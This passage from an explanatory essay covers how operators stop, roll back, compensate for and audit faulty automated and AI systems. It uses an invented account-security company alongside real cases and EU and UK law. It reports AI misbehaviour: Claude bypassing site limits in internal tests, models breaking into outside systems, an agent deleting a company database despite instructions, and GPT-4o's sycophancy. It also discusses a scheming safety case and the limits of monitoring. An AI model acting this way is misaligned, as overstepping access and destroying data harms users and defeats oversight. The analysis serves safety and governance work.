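Narrowing a system's permissions removes one ability and leaves the rest of the service running. If the fault affects only customers with a new phone, the company can stop the system from locking those customers' accounts and let it continue with everyone else's. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports a much broader restriction: after the false tip, Anthropic turned off live web access for all its internal evaluations. This stops every error of that kind, but also every legitimate test that needs the web.

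Rollback is slower but restores the whole service. OpenAI first made a quick change to the instructions to limit the harm, then returned fully to the previous version, which is a sensible pattern for a large system. Retraining is usually slowest, because engineers have to find the cause, collect examples and test the result, so it should follow a stop or a rollback. At 75 extra lockouts an hour, a fault left running during a week of retraining would cause 12,600.

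### Finding and compensating those already harmed

Stopping a system does not repair the harm it has already done, and an operator that waits for complaints will find only some of the people harmed. In Michigan, people appealed fewer than 5,000, or 7%, of about 67,700 fraud findings from the period when the state made automatic findings. The state had to review the rest itself, and finished two years after it had stopped the automatic findings.

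Finding the people affected is difficult too. The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) reports that by February 2019 the state had refunded more than $20.8 million, but about 500 residents had still not claimed their money.

Refunds also repaired only part of the damage. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost homes and cars, went bankrupt, and were still failing credit checks years later. About 3,000 of them shared a $20 million settlement for such losses, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal costs. A court gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), more than eight years after the state stopped the findings.

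The invented company can do much better if it acts in bulk. Suppose the fault ran for a day:

1. The company lists every lock from that day, about 9,800 in all, of which 2,000 are wrong.
2. It doesn't try to work out which ones. It invites all 9,800 account holders to prove their identity another way, and unlocks the accounts of those who succeed.
3. It contacts them by more than one route, because a thief may control the email address, and phones people who don't respond.
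4. It clears the marks that the wrongful locks left behind. If a family's tablet stays on the list of suspect devices, the system will go on locking that family's accounts after engineers have fixed the original fault.
5. It pays everyone it wrongly locked out a small fixed sum without asking for a claim, and accepts claims for larger losses, such as a missed flight.

The fixed sum will be too much for some customers and too little for others, but it reaches people who would never have applied. In Michigan, the money the agency had taken was often a small part of what people lost, which is why the larger claims matter.

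### What has to exist beforehand

All of this requires the company to keep a record of each decision, including the inputs as they were at the time, the version of the system, the reason for the decision and the reviewer's verdict. Government Technology reports that when the Michigan agency moved to MiDAS, some old data became corrupted or disappeared, and one official returned an appeal because nobody could recreate the decision the claimant was appealing.

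Good records let an operator look for harm it didn't notice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 stored transcripts that found three cases in which models had broken into outside systems during tests. The search had missed a set of transcripts, where staff found a fourth case, from January, in August. Anthropic then ran a simple scan of 481 million transcripts and had a model review the 9.2 million it selected. The review found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. Without the stored transcripts, the January case would probably have stayed unknown.

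The operator also needs saved versions of the system to return to. Each version should include the instructions, thresholds and reference data as well as the model, because they also affect the system's behaviour. If a supplier hosts the model, the operator should find out how long the supplier will keep the old version available.

Somebody must have the authority to stop the system at any hour without asking permission. *Assured Autonomy*, by Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), proposes that operators should give a system more autonomy only when each safety property, including the ability to recover, has a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance and a named person responsible. Michigan had the signal, in the judges' rulings, but apparently had no action chosen in advance and no named person responsible.

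Finally, the operator has to practise recovery. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which is Railway's own account, the company had off-site copies for disasters. But the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and for more than a day Railway could not tell its customer whether the data could be recovered. A rehearsal would have shown in advance whether recovery was possible and how long it took. The invented company could rehearse by returning 1% of customers to the old version every month and timing each step.

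### How fast correction goes wrong

An operator that stops a system more readily will more often stop one that is working properly. If the invented company set its automatic stop at 18 flags an hour instead of 30, chance alone would trigger it about once a fortnight. Each time, genuine customers would have to prove their identity for no reason. After several false alarms, staff may start to override the stop or raise its threshold without checking what other problems it would then miss.

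A hurried repair can also cause a new fault. PocketOS lost its database because an agent was trying to fix something else. OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company thinks together they weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. Engineers who test a patch only on its own likewise don't learn how it interacts with the rest of the system.

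Rollback is safer but still has risks. The old version may not recognise a phone that came out last month, and thieves may already know the old version's weaknesses. It may also be unable to read records the new version wrote in a different format. OpenAI says its rollback took 24 hours partly because it wanted to avoid introducing new problems.

Much of the test evidence for one version also doesn't carry over to the next, since a clean test strictly counts only for the version tested. Suppose the company releases a new version every week and checks 1,000 random actions a day. Each version gets 7,000 checks. Even if they find no wrongful lockouts, the upper bound on the rate is still 4.3 in 10,000, nearly three times the company's limit of 1.5 in 10,000, so the company may never find out whether any version meets the limit.

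If people have already checked the old version's decisions on 400,000 cases, the company can reuse some of that work by running the new version on the same cases. Where the two versions agree, the old verdicts still apply. If they disagree on 0.1% of cases, people need to check only those 400, which takes about 67 hours at ten minutes each. Checking all 400,000 would take about 3,300 hours, even at 30 seconds each. Reusing the verdicts works only if the old cases still resemble live ones and engineers haven't used them to train the new version. Random variation in the model's outputs will also add some disagreements unrelated to the update.

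Rollback avoids most of this loss because the old version already has test results and a record of live use. That is a good reason to prefer rollback to a patch whenever the old version was acceptable.

### Does readiness to correct justify releasing earlier?

Supporters of early release argue that some faults appear only in live use, so more testing delays the benefits without finding those faults. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that it can't predict every issue and that real-world use helps it spot subtle ones. Its tests had mostly looked good, and the fault became clear within three days of release.

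The same episode also supports the opposite view. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before release that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call". It has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when the numbers look good. It also plans to try some updates first on volunteers. This keeps part of the benefit of live use while exposing fewer people who never agreed to take part.

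Dai and colleagues object more generally to relying on correction. They argue that rare failures can cause most of a system's harm, so good average performance is weak evidence of safety. They say designers should build in limits and test against the worst conditions instead of filtering out bad results afterwards. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how much harm this would prevent. Their requirements include recovery, so they agree with supporters of early release that developers should prepare for correction, but disagree about what it can replace.

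The formula can settle part of the dispute. Suppose a new version would prevent 20 wrongful lockouts a day, but has a 10% chance of containing the fault that causes 1,800 extra ones a day. Another month of testing would reveal the fault. Releasing now prevents 600 lockouts over the month if the version is sound, or 540 on average after allowing for the chance that it isn't. The risk of the fault adds an average of 180 lockouts for each day it would run before being corrected. Early release is therefore better if the company can correct the fault within three days. The prepared company should release now, while the unprepared one, which would take 68 hours to correct the fault, would gain almost nothing.

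The result depends on how quickly operators can correct errors, and they can easily overestimate their speed. Michigan could have switched off its automatic findings at any time, but took 22 months to do so. Operators should use a correction time they have measured in rehearsals, including the time to notice a problem as well as the time to stop the system. The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally serious and repairable, so it doesn't support releasing a system early if any of its possible errors is irreversible. The company that gains from an early release usually doesn't bear the harm from the system's errors.

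### Harm that is complete before anyone notices

No one could have interrupted the PocketOS deletion, because it was over before a person could have read an alert. When an action is that fast, a correction can prevent the harm only if it is finished before the harm becomes final. The invented company has seven days to catch a wrong change of address, because nothing ships before then. It may have an hour to undo a lockout if the customer is trying to board a plane, and it would have no time to undo a permanent deletion.

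An operator that can't respond faster may be able to delay the harm. When the agent deleted PocketOS's volume, Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted data immediately. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since applied the same delay to both, and now also delays the deletion of backups.

The agent also should never have been able to delete anything. It had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses. Crane says Railway gave no warning that the token could delete live data and offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious. On either account, a narrower token would have prevented the deletion, which the agent carried out despite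 written instructions against destructive commands.

A delay helps only if someone notices the problem before the delay ends. Crane knew within minutes, so 48 hours would have been more than enough. If an agent deleted an archive that nobody opened until the following month, the same delay would end long before anyone noticed the loss.

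## Showing outsiders that the system is safe

The invented company now has test results, audit samples and correction times measured in rehearsals, but it has an interest in believing that this evidence proves its system safe. Regulators and customers therefore need to see how the evidence supports that conclusion and check it for themselves.

### A safety case for the invented company

In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers write a safety case for a particular use of a system. The safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. A good one also lists its defeaters, the doubts that would break the argument if true.

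The company might claim that its system causes no more than an agreed amount of harm while handling up to 2 million actions a day. To support this, it would need a smaller claim for each harm on its list. Three of them might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| On an ordinary day, the system wrongly locks out at most 300 customers | Daily human checks give an estimate of 200, with a standard error of about 25 | Some customers lose access without any lock for people to check |
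| No single fault wrongly locks out more than 5,000 customers | The system can make only 420 locks an hour, and staff stopped a rehearsed fault in 2 hours 15 minutes | A fault goes unnoticed for 12 hours |
| The system never deletes an account | Ordinary code rejected every deletion in hundreds of millions of simulated cases | The system finds another route to the database, as the agent at PocketOS did |

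The weakest part of the argument is the time it takes to notice a fault. If staff always stopped a fault within 2 hours 15 minutes, the fault could lock out at most 945 people. But in the rehearsals, the AI reviewer's flags alerted staff. If the reviewer made the same mistake as the system, it would raise no flags, and staff might not notice until appeals piled up the next day. By then the system could have made 10,080 wrongful locks, twice the number claimed.

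The company can't fix this by lowering the limit to 208 locks an hour, because it normally makes about 333 an hour. It could instead have someone phone ten locked-out customers every four hours. Normally about one call in 40 or 50 would reach a genuine customer. In the worst case nearly every call would, and staff would know within hours.

### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They reasoned that to cause such harm, a model would need basic awareness of its own situation and the ability to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans. Their tests suggested that Gemini did not meet these requirements.

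Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined that argument from outside the company. Six reviewers each gave it about a day a week for three months. They worked roughly as follows:

1. Each reviewer read the case alone and noted concerns, before the group's opinion could influence them.
2. They checked whether each conclusion followed from the step before, and listed the defeaters they found.
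3. They worked out their own list of ways in which the model could cause severe harm.
4. They judged how strongly each test result supported the claim that relied on it.
5. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case did not justify deployment.

The reviewers found some basic gaps. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included any single incident that cost more than $1 billion. The case covered "internal deployment", but it was unclear whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

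The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to the idea that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own threshold, and both events were accidents, while DeepMind's argument concerned deliberate harm. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one change can pass ordinary controls and do enormous damage.

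The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in actual use.

DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, and that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues objected that DeepMind's paper never specified what this oversight consisted of. They also found the comparison with employees weak because AI systems act faster and at greater scale, their errors are more likely to occur together, and they may produce more than people can review. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias and fatigue.

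This objection would apply to the invented company if it wrote "staff supervise the system" in its safety case. The company would have to state who watches which measure, what triggers a response, and how often staff caught planted faults.

Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices want evidence about a product and about how the company builds and changes it, including whether the company is organised to deal with problems. Barrett and colleagues argue that the same should hold for AI systems capable of severe harm, because tests describe a model only at one point in time. When OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o despite its expert testers' doubts, the failure was partly organisational.

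The review has limits. The reviewers applied the standards of a real deployment decision to what may have been a research exercise, and they had little contact with DeepMind. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop the review method. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, which helps counter a developer's optimism but can make a case look worse than it is. They did praise DeepMind for publishing the argument, and said its shortcomings reflected the state of the field.

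### When performance evidence may be enough

A company whose system can do only limited harm can reply that these demands are excessive. If the system sends an unneeded password-reset message, a customer is briefly puzzled. The system handles millions of such requests, so the company can measure its error rate precisely, and outsiders can see that the harm is small without knowing how carefully the engineers worked.

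The review gives this reply some indirect support. Barrett and colleagues say that more critical systems need more rigorous safety cases, and that how critical a system is depends on how severe the harm could be, how many people are exposed to it and how well anyone can control it. They limit their objection about product evidence to systems that could cause severe harm.

The reply works for reset messages and, with the hourly limit, mostly for account locks. It works less well when safety depends on fast correction, because the company then relies on staff as well as software, and staff can ignore a warning for more than a year, as Michigan's agency did. So even a low-stakes system needs some evidence about the organisation, such as how quickly staff correct errors in unannounced rehearsals. Performance evidence alone is no longer enough if the system starts to approve requests to replace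 both contact details, because a single error can then give an account to the wrong person.

The evidence also goes out of date. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer justify how long its safety case stays valid and say what behaviour would invalidate it. A company that releases a new version every week would therefore have to decide which changes require a new case.

### What EU law requires, and when

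The EU's AI Act reserves its main oversight duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as decisions about jobs, credit and public benefits, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most of the systems described so far probably fall outside both lists. The credit-scoring entry excludes fraud detection, and Annex III doesn't list content moderation, coding agents or ordinary account security. But Annex III would cover a benefits agency's use of a system like Michigan's MiDAS.

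Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the developer, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, under a written monitoring plan. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The monitoring duty matters partly because a provider that never looks for incidents may have few to report.

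Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a regulation amending the Act, postponed that date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

The amended Act is less clear about when Article 72 starts to apply. The amendment delays three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 72 is in a different chapter, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those delayed. The European Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance on monitoring plans. Providers will probably treat the monitoring duty as starting in December 2027.

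A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the system is meant for use by public authorities, its providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed significantly. An operator that retrains its model every night will have to work out when the accumulated changes become significant.

It is also unclear what level of oversight will satisfy a regulator. Companies that follow the EU's official technical standards are presumed to comply with the AI Act, but the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments to the Act more cosmetic than real. Raposo thinks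 the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only gained the EU time. People who want stronger oversight can also object to the delay, because operators can run most high-risk systems until the end of 2027 without meeting Article 14, which requires human oversight.

### Rights over a single decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and it covers more than high-risk AI. A company may fully automate a significant decision about a person only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

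Companies could once easily avoid the EU's rules on automated decisions if one calculated a score and another acted on it, because each could say that the other had decided. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU closed most of this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank decided. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a card network whose fraud score a bank follows automatically, if a refused payment affects the cardholder seriously enough.

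Article 22 may change, because the Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of wider changes to the GDPR. In March 2026, EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, found that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next day, White reported that talks could start only once the Parliament had agreed its own position (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until the institutions adopt a new text, the existing article and the SCHUFA ruling stand.

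The UK has gone further in loosening its rule. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 in February 2026. Companies can now make most significant decisions by machine without a contract or consent, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision, let them contest it and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, so one that a person approves with a routine click may still count.

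California defines involvement more precisely. Under rules the state approved in September 2025, a person is involved only if they know how to interpret the system's output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A clerk who approves an account lock every 30 seconds would struggle to meet that definition. If nobody is involved in this sense, a business making decisions about matters such as lending, housing or jobs must tell people in advance, and must generally let them opt out or appeal to a human. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

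### Overseeing decisions that nobody sees

Article 14 requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the way people use it. It doesn't require a person to look at every output, though it comes close for some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, where two people must normally confirm a match. An operator can therefore argue that overseeing the system as a whole meets the duty.

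*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct or stop individual outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, people study results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, people enforce laws and contracts, for example by ordering a company to retrain a model.

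At the invented company, the real-time layer would be the engineer who can stop the system and the 42 people who decide on requests to replace both contact details. The systemic layer would be the team that checks the audit sample. The third layer would be a compliance officer who doesn't report to the engineering manager. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, the company's best evidence would be how many planted faults its staff caught and how quickly, while the number of people with "oversight" in their job title would be weak evidence.

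Article 22 gives each person a right that applies to individual decisions, so overseeing the system as a whole is not enough. A good monthly average does not help a locked-out customer. But the company needs people to review only the decisions that customers contest. If 80 customers a day appeal and each case takes ten minutes, two people can handle the work.

Critics doubt that arrangements like these always count as oversight. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that the AI Act and other texts confuse oversight with control. They use "control" for measures that prevent failures before or during operation, and "oversight" for measures that mostly detect failures afterwards or create incentives to avoid them. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to some form of control. Reviewing a sample of yesterday's decisions can't prevent yesterday's errors, so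 if those errors are irreversible, no amount of sampling makes the system safe. This is a good reason to block deletions in code instead of promising to review them.

Manheim and Homewood also warn that a human in the loop can be a "veneer", when a company has someone approve decisions but designs the process so that their judgement changes nothing. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. Even people with the power to refuse can miss most of what they should catch, as the experiment with planted dangerous commands showed.

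Oversight can also fail when nobody can recognise the error. Manheim and Homewood point out that reading logs helps only if the reader can work out what happened. If a lock looks justified on the record and the customer never complains, reviewers could read every case and still approve it. They conclude that for some deployments no existing method of supervision is adequate. They propose that operators document which method they use and how it achieves its purpose, which would at least expose the cases where the explanation is unconvincing.

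### What outside auditors need

An auditor who receives only a company's summary can check whether the figures add up, but not whether the company reported them honestly. To test the claim of 300 wrongful lockouts a day, the auditor needs more than the summary.

- **Logs of every decision.** The records that the company keeps for tracing its own faults will do, if they also show what happened after each decision.
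- **A sample that the auditor draws.** If the company picks 1,000 cases, it can pick easy ones. It should fix the complete log first, for example by lodging a digital fingerprint of the file that would reveal any later change. Only then should the auditor choose cases at random.
- **Incident reports.** These should include near misses and faults that the company has already repaired, with their causes and the correction time for each.

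A random sample from an incomplete log is still misleading, so the auditor also has to check for missing entries. One way is to collect 100 complaints about wrongful lockouts directly from customers and look for each lockout in the log. If the company had deleted 5% of wrongful lockouts, the chance of finding all 100 would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. This method can't detect deleted cases that nobody complained about.

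The auditor and the company must also agree in advance on what to measure. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recall the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer used the same data to reply that a given score meant the same risk for both groups.

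The invented company could end up in the same dispute. Suppose 98% of its locks are correct in each of two cities, but thieves attack accounts in one city ten times as often as in the other. The system will lock about ten times as many accounts per customer there, so it will wrongly lock out about ten times the share of genuine customers. The company could then cite the equal accuracy of its locks while a critic cited the tenfold difference in customers' risk of being wrongly locked out, and both would be correct.

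### What auditors usually get

Access mostly depends on who requests it. The first two columns below follow the summary by Vadlamani and colleagues, and the third applies that summary to the invented company.

| Who looks | Usual access | At the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own teams | Everything | The model, its training data and all logs |
| Trusted outside auditors | Documents and controlled tests | Test reports, and perhaps a sample that the company prepared |
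| Regulators | Documents and logs, sometimes the system's workings | Whatever the law entitles them to demand |
| Researchers and campaigners | Inputs and outputs only | Test accounts, to see whether the system locks them |
| Users | Their own experience | Their own lockout and any reason the company gives |

Researchers who can only send inputs and watch outputs may find an obvious fault, but they can't estimate how often a rare one occurs. If they tested 300 accounts and saw no wrongful lockouts, they could rule out only lockout error rates above about 1 in 100. Vadlamani and colleagues say that competition is making AI companies more secretive about their data and models, so outsiders increasingly have to work this way.

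*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) found that companies reported AI incidents only through voluntary programmes, and that AI companies had declined to commit to sharing information with public bodies. The amended AI Act has since gone further. Under it, the Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of the high-risk systems among these must report serious incidents to the office. It can inspect premises, copy records, order a company to explain its system or preserve data, and appoint independent auditors. But the office has to suspect a problem or choose to look before it uses these powers, and most account-security systems will never come to its attention.

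People affected by a system can sometimes gather evidence themselves. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org, that Uber drivers have defended their rights at work by using their GDPR right to see their own data. Turki also cites a European Trade Union Institute study, which found that the proposed GDPR amendments would weaken workers' data rights. If customers of the invented company pooled their records, they might show that the system treats people with prepaid phones unfairly, even if no single record revealed it.

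### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies have some legitimate reasons to withhold data. The invented company's logs show where its customers were, which devices they used and who has been a victim of theft. If the company gives an auditor 30,000 case files, the auditor could lose them. Removing names reduces the risk, but an auditor may need to phone a customer to find out whether a lock was wrong. Deleting old records also protects privacy, but it makes past decisions impossible to audit.

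Stein and Dunlop note that other sectors have found workable compromises. For example, the UK's Office for National Statistics receives anonymised payment data from card companies and publishes economic figures from it. But totals like these are more useful for tracking trends than for judging individual decisions. To have individual decisions checked, the company could let auditors read full records on its secure computers and take away only their verdicts. Only a few named people would make any calls to customers.

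Publishing the rules would show thieves what triggers a lock. That is a good reason to keep the rules from the public, but not from an auditor. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer who withholds evidence say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. The more critical the system, the more access those reviewers should have.

Courts have started to apply a similar idea. SCHUFA had cited trade secrecy when it refused to tell the loan applicant how it weighted the data behind the score. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit check had led a phone company to refuse a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court held that the customer had a right to an understandable explanation of how the check had used their data, and that a complex formula would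 not be enough. A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to know.
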